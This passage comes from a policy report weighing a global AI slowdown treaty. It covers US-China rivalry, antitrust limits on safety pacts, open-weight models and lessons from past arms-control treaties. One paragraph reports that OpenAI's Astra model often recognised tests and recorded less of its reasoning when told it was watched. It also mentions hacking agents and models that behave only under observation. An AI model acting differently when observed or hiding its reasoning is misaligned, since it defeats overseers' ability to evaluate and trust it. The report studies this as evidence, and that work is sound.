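A second difficulty is that China may not want to bargain with a country that is trying to hold it back. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report on Chinese coverage by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who calls it contradictory to seek both China's cooperation and a wider lead over China. Russian and Chinese state media have an interest in making this argument, but Western critics agree. Shultz thinks Amodei is inflaming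 relations with the country that the United States most needs to work with. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that the controls may be sound and objects mainly to the rhetoric. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose.

The New Indian Express applies the game-theory model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in which a leading state may prefer to pause while the state behind it races to overtake. It interprets the model as showing that this situation ends when the weaker state comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. On that interpretation, sharing evidence about incidents would do more for an agreement than export controls. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, citing a 2025 report that warned China might attack Taiwan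 or disrupt American AI projects while it still could.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. When companies are closely matched, they feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments become reluctant to regulate them. If China fell further behind, it would have more reason to want the United States slowed, but also more reason to suspect that a limit would make its inferiority permanent. Events since September offer only a little evidence. The two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents while export controls were still in force, so the controls do not rule out all cooperation, but a hotline does not require either side to give up any capability.

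### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Under Amodei's second step, competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products, which is close to what a cartel does. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from a society of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because engineers who competed on price would do unsafe work. The Court said that competitors cannot defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

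A pact to delay new models because racing is dangerous looks uncomfortably similar. Companies would probably face less legal risk if they agreed only on common tests or shared reports of incidents, since each would still decide for itself when to train and release its models. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and asks the government for an antitrust waiver. By early November, lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

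There are two ways around the problem. A company can slow down on its own, which involves no agreement but may lose it customers. Or Congress can order every company to slow down, and American competition law generally lets rivals lobby together for such an order. The November essay, with its five principles for legislation, mostly takes the second approach, which makes a waiver less important but makes the plan depend on Congress.

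### The charge of self-interest

Critics on the left and the right suspect that the plan would serve Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rich, established companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but matters less to him than his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

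The evaluators' independence is easier to check than Amodei's sincerity. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found that organisation, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Karpf expects evaluators on modest salaries to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, and argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government sends them and can fine the bank.

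Amodei's November essay answers some of this. Under its proposals, evaluators could come from the government or hold a government licence. States could pass stricter laws than Congress, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably not ask for the last two provisions.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes the essay but distrusts Anthropic. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Hot Air reproduces another complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with 10^25 FLOP, when today's frontier models use about 10^27. Such a law could apply to companies well behind the frontier,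 although Amodei says he does not intend this. A proposal can be sound even if its author profits from it, but these bills are a reason to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for. Bullock suggests that someone draft the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. This is a serious gap because outsiders have few other ways to check the companies' claims about themselves.

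Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. It also says that delaying the next training run freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei says he will extend that delay if he is not satisfied by January. The company's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants Congress to impose, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

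All these steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can reverse them. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the training delay and that Anthropic chose it as a precaution. A sceptic quoted by Hot Air thinks the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a precaution. An evaluator with an employee's access to the company's plans could find out which account is true.

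## The case against a global restriction

People oppose a global limit on AI for very different reasons. Some expect a rival to cheat, and perfect verification would answer most of their worry. Others object to what the limit would do even if everybody obeyed it. Perfect verification would not address their objection, and some of them would fear it more than imperfect verification.

### A rival that cheats

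The most common objection in Washington is that China would gain whatever America gave up. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying in September that if the United States rushes into regulation, it "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

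In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argues that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that delayed American releases by one month could put that lead at risk. A treaty would add the danger of secret violations. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. If a short lead is decisive, and a one-party state can hide a project better than a country with a free press, a treaty would mostly restrain democracies. Amodei is still open to an agreement, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), but he wants either "ironclad verifiability" or terms so limited that cheating would bring no decisive military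 advantage.

Cruz assumes that American robots would obey Americans. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the two countries face the trust dilemma, in which neither gains by cheating if the other complies.

Anyone who broke the agreement would also find it harder to make progress alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead, yet Chinese models have trailed by only about seven. Distillation from American models may account for six and a half months of the difference. Chinese companies also save money by waiting until datasets become cheap and others have shown which techniques work. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies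 would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are based on little evidence, and they describe a slowdown by the United States alone. Applied to a treaty, they suggest that a secret Chinese project would move more slowly because it would have no leader to follow. The effect would be smaller if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, because Chinese companies would then already be getting less from American models. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards.

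The same numbers may make the rivalry objection stronger for Chinese officials than for American ones. If China kept the agreement and the United States broke it, China would face a rival with 16 times its computing power.

If verification were perfect, neither side could cheat unseen, and the argument about cheating would fail. But a state could still leave the agreement openly and race ahead with the chips it had kept, so the drafters would have to ensure that a departing state could not advance quickly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted by CBS News, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This needs no trust or inspectors, but it gives neither country a reason to give up a capability that the other keeps.

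### Lost benefits and doubtful forecasts

Verification does not reduce the benefits lost to a halt, and that loss is greatest when everyone complies. Zuckerberg and his wife founded Biohub, a research organisation, to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects AI to help reach that goal much sooner. He thinks the long-term answer to risks from new discoveries is faster science. He also doubts some of the dangers, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem with them. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases began to appear.

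The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike from physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no established theory of it, so a survey of experts only collects their guesses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. That would leave time to fix problems as they arise.

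Whether a halt would save lives overall depends heavily on forecasts, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI forbidden by a halt would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year delay would result in 120 million deaths that could have been prevented. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point by which the halt lowers the chance of extinction saves 80 million lives on average, so a reduction of 1.5 points would offset the delay. On these numbers, someone should accept the delay if they think a halt would cut the risk by ten points, but not if they think it would cut it by a tenth of a point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt.

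Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody knows r. But nobody knows how many deaths advanced AI would prevent either, and the promise to end disease is also a forecast without precedent. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, answers more practically that a halt would leave today's models in use and that people have barely begun to exploit them. Most proposals would also spare specialised medical AI. The harm from a halt would therefore be smaller, but patients whose cures depend on a prohibited model would still go without them.

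The clear evidence of harm that Zuckerberg is waiting for might come late, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety when a model can tell that it is being tested. Rodriguez reports that when outside researchers tested OpenAI's Astra model, it could tell around half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the researchers told it that someone was reading.

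### Power in a few hands

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others raise. He argues in his essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He is writing about American policy, not a treaty, but a treaty would also need a good deal of central control, because someone would have to decide who may train a large model and for what purpose. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector would have to approve every monitored training run in the United States, including one for a model that might help Chinese dissidents evade censorship.

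Smaller companies fear that a limit would protect their largest competitors. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell to the incumbents or close. China's *Global Times* makes a similar complaint about countries, charging that Amodei's slowdown would "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

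How far this applies to a treaty depends on the treaty's design. A ceiling on capability at today's frontier would stop the leaders from advancing and let Bellamy's institute catch up. A low compute cap would keep the leaders ahead if companies could go on selling their existing models, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have models trained with perhaps a thousand times the computing that MIRI's draft allows a newcomer. Governments could make them license those models to competitors on fair terms, but more organizations would then have access to the most powerful models.

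Open-weight models are a check on both companies and governments, because nobody can switch them off. In July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open models, technology companies defended open-weight models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the open-source research group EleutherAI. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

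An export-control order against Anthropic's models from the month before supports them. The Next Web describes it as the first to target specific models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability. Three days after the resulting shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded the order's reversal.

Amodei's July post is the best reply to the letter. He opposes a ban on open weights as a category and agrees that they help competition, but he wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence would take years. Wide access might keep the two sides balanced in Zuckerberg's example of superintelligent lawyers, but not in a pandemic where the vaccine arrives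 two years after the virus.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications that become more valuable when models are free. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies.

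Zuckerberg extends the balance-of-power argument to superintelligence itself. He expects many agents, each loyal to its user, to hold one another in check. Aguirre asked what made Meta "think they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Zuckerberg's answer is that people will adopt only agents they trust, so companies will have solved alignment by the time billions use them. But people may well trust an agent that behaves only while someone is watching. Zuckerberg also concedes that a self-improving system could gain more effective computing power than everyone else combined, and in that case there would be no balance.

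Perfect verification would make the worry about power worse, since an agency that knew of every AI project in the world would be more powerful than one that knew of only some. But it would also help people who fear governments, because foreign inspectors would watch states as well as companies, and no government could secretly build what it forbade its citizens to build.

### Computing and research as free thought

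Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that Americans have a right to encounter and judge ideas, including ideas that AI produces. He says legislators who restrict AI's output assume that citizens cannot think for themselves. He sees the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies. Barthold is criticizing laws on what chatbots may tell people. A compute cap would not dictate what chatbots say, but it would prevent some models from existing, and the public would never receive what those models could have produced.

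In a 2011 lecture, *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that a government that wants to forbid a program ends up monitoring people's machines, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. He was talking mainly about copyright, but training an AI model also involves running a program.

Supporters of a cap can answer that they want to regulate an industrial process. The smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would monitor, sixteen H100 chips, costs about half a million dollars, and people don't need one to write a novel or run a newspaper. This answer is good today but may not last. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to hold capability constant. Regulators would then be monitoring small businesses and hobbyists.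 MIRI's draft is meant to avoid this by restricting research that improves algorithms, but that would protect ordinary computing by limiting free inquiry.

The research restrictions would be a heavy burden because they cover teaching and publishing. Officials would have to judge which ideas were dangerous, and cautious scientists would probably abandon some harmless projects. Governments have kept nuclear weapon designs secret for decades without censoring the rest of physics, which suggests that a narrow ban can stay narrow. But dangerous AI research is harder to separate from harmless research, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one.

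Restrictions on open weights would also reduce privacy. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data back to the provider. Without these models, more people would have to send their questions to a company that can record them.

A global restriction would threaten civil liberties most if its verification had to be perfect. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's messages, but to be certain that nobody was doing forbidden research, they would have to monitor what researchers write and say.

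### Models that anyone can already download

A treaty would come too late to restrict the capable models that are already public. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the institute's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

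The Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 148 on that index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's. That is nearly six times MIRI's ceiling but below the 10^25 threshold for the pause in the House bill. Newer open models are stronger. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

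If open models lag by four months, open models as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would have appeared by about November. The lag may be longer for hacking. AISI measured lags of up to about 10 months for most of 2025, and a 10-month lag would move the date to May 2027.

MIRI's drafters accept that a treaty could not recall models people have already downloaded, and that owners of small clusters could go on running them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. Even perfect monitoring of data centres would not reveal copies on private drives, and searching those drives would be exactly the surveillance that civil libertarians fear.

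Governments cannot recall AI models that have already been made public, which weakens the case for a treaty more for some dangers than for others. Some of the models criminals would need to hack hospitals or design viruses may already be public, and governments will need better defences against these attacks with or without a treaty. Nobody has released a superintelligence, so a treaty could still prevent one. But developers will keep releasing more capable models while governments negotiate.

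## What past arms treaties achieved

Governments have negotiated limits on dangerous technologies before, often after those technologies had started to spread, and there are cases to support both hopeful and skeptical views of the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can bring even rival powers to cooperate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that distrusts arms control, argues that Washington is so keen to protect the negotiating process that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

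### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear operations, from uranium mines to reactors, and license and inspect the rest. The officials who developed the idea thought inspection alone would fail, because a civilian nuclear programme takes a country most of the way to a bomb. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

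The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto or to let foreign inspectors travel freely in its territory. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

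The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States kept its weapons. China might see a halt in AI development as similarly one-sided if the United States kept its best models during the transition. However, the plan's failure is weak evidence about what a fairer offer could achieve, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and he might have refused any terms.

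### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms treaties are scarce partly because states often refuse inspection, which reveals too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and what else is there. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could calm such fears by letting inspectors in.

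In their model, one state could build a weapon, and another could respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. An agreement has to meet two conditions. Inspection must be good enough that cheating does not pay, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. They call this the security requirement. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, an agreement is possible only when

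τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max),

where τ(min) is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating and τ(max) is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of inspection will work.

The prisoner's dilemma earlier in this report shows how this can happen. Mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state, a mutual race was worth 1, and cheating was worse than restraint once the chance of detection, p, rose above one third. Suppose inspection also gives the inspecting state secrets worth s × p if it breaks the agreement and races. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1 + sp, so the inspecting state will keep it only while p is below 2/s. If s is 4, the agreement can hold for any p between one third and one half. If s is 8, p must be above one third to deter cheating but below one quarter to stop the inspecting state from breaking the agreement, so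 no agreement is possible.

The model also implies that if inspection leaked nothing useful, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. This matters for AI because many opponents of a treaty think the gain from cheating is too large for any agreement to survive. But Coe and Vaynman's result assumes that the agreement does not slow the response. A state that had dismantled its chips could detect a violation immediately and still be unable to catch up.

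### Ships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms rivalries, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One is the competition between the great powers after the First World War. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and its successors limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. The treaties did not provide for inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies or journalists would notice it.

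The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so outsiders could not tell whether a country was complying. Inspectors had been able to tell the difference in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them to its own bases because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would lose faith in British protection if the French found out.

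The naval limits held for more than a decade. Governments spent less on large warships but kept building other weapons. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A limit that gives one country a smaller force than its rivals may therefore last only as long as that country accepts it.

Satellites later helped countries monitor each other's missiles, as spies had helped them monitor battleships. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By 1972 the two countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreements, which froze the number of missile launchers and restricted missile defences. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. A compute cap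 has a similar weakness, since it limits the size of a training run but not the quality of the algorithms.

Medium-range missiles were harder to count because trucks could move them at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The second round of talks produced a narrower scheme. Inspectors would watch one production site in each country, and a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. This scheme made possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

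The INF Treaty also shows how slowly governments can react to violations. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States stayed in the treaty until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy's complaint fits this case better than an earlier one, in which the Soviet Union built a radar in Siberia that broke the limits on missile defence. American satellites found the radar in 1983, the United States kept protesting, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

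New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's bases a year. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the two sides had by then abandoned the INF Treaty and two others, on conventional forces in Europe and on surveillance flights. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

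The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had fallen to 12,241, according to a Stockholm research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the remaining warheads. Treaties caused only part of the decline. The end of the Cold War also contributed, and both countries scrapped thousands of weapons without a treaty.

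New START's tested inspection system did not save the treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully design verification. Vaynman's later work also gives politics a larger role. Her 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, holds that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement between adversaries possible. Good inspection may be necessary for an AI treaty, but it would not keep the United States and China in one if they stopped wanting it.

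### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Lee and Nacht (2020) set out its terms. Countries without the weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear energy. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament.

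In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that about twenty countries would have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later gave them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

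The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was weak at first. France and China stayed out for more than twenty years, and several countries with active weapons programmes refused to sign. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, which draws lessons for AI, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. An AI agreement could also start weak and grow stronger, but the NPT had decades to do so, and an AI agreement might not have that long if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

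The worst gap in the NPT's inspection rules was that they gave inspectors little power to look beyond what a country declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. It requires governments to report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often with a day's notice, and test dust for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is optional, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran applied it for a time and stopped in 2021.

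Iraq after 1991 is another of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially of presidential palaces and of the office that hid the weapons programmes, because that office also ran Saddam's personal security. He had good reason to fear for his safety, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

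Coe and Vaynman argue that a government can have secrets unrelated to the banned weapon, and that its rivals may mistake its efforts to protect those secrets for cheating. This is better supported than their broader claim that the Iraq war would have been avoided if inspection had not threatened the regime. The broader claim is doubtful because inspectors returned in late 2002 with much wider access and the invasion went ahead anyway.

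Inspectors caught North Korea breaking the NPT, but enforcement did not stop it from building a bomb. The country joined the treaty in 1985, and inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in exchange for aid. That deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. It claimed that it had to give only one more day of the required three months' notice, because it had suspended its first withdrawal a day before it took effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

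According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is probably true of finished weapons, but North Korea was a member when it separated its first plutonium, so membership did not keep it from getting most of the way to a weapon.

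In May 2026 the conference that reviews the NPT every five years ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Afterwards its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

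Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on the habit of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers, which resisted serious talk of disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives evidence of this resistance. By the fourth draft, negotiators had cut criticism of expanding arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

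Despite the failure, the treaty still binds its 191 members, and inspections do not depend on the review conference. The failure does support MIRI's choice of a small council for an AI agreement, since 191 governments that must all agree will struggle to revise anything quickly. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm, because other governments can now see that accepting inspections does not protect a site from being bombed. The attackers did not need inspectors to locate Iran's main enrichment plants, which intelligence agencies had found without the IAEA's help.

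### Did the treaty slow proliferation?

The low number of nuclear powers does not prove that the NPT worked, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons sign a treaty, while 10 interested countries stay out and three of them build a bomb. None of the members and 30 percent of the non-members would then have the bomb, even though the treaty changed nothing. This problem, called selection bias, affects studies of treaties in general. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) acknowledge in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that it is a very real problem.

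CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are poor because few countries have built nuclear weapons and governments hide when their programmes start and stop, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

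The most careful attempt to deal with selection is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, and then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with about 11 percent of members.

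Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. CSIS says that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But they could be that large, since a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide its intentions. The treaty probably slowed proliferation, but how much is uncertain.

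In a different statistical model, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, the treaty and the institutions around it discourage countries from starting a nuclear programme but make countries that already have one less likely to give it up. If AI follows the same pattern, a treaty would do more to keep other countries from starting AI programmes than to stop the United States and China, which already have large ones.

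American power may explain some of the effect that researchers attribute to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for nuclear weapons, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. A treaty restricting AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves, and no third country could put comparable pressure on either.

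### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. They raised the matter privately with Moscow. Boris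 Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Diplomats spent six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The case closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. A small laboratory can make either a vaccine or a weapon with the same equipment, so inspectors would have to look at everything to be sure that a country was complying.

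The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strictest inspection systems of any arms treaty. Its members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle certain substances, where companies can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stocks, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes.

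A country may keep chemical weapons that it doesn't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces kept using chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. A year later, Britain accused it of using an undeclared nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury.

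Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that member's territory. Only the convention's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection, by a three-quarters majority. No member has ever demanded one. The accuser might have to reveal how it knew where to look, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. Drafters who want the same power in an AI treaty should therefore plan for governments' reluctance to use it. Routine or random inspections would avoid this problem because they require no accusation.

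### How AI compares

The table compares AI chips and algorithms with the weapons in these cases. The times are rough because they depend on how advanced a country already is.

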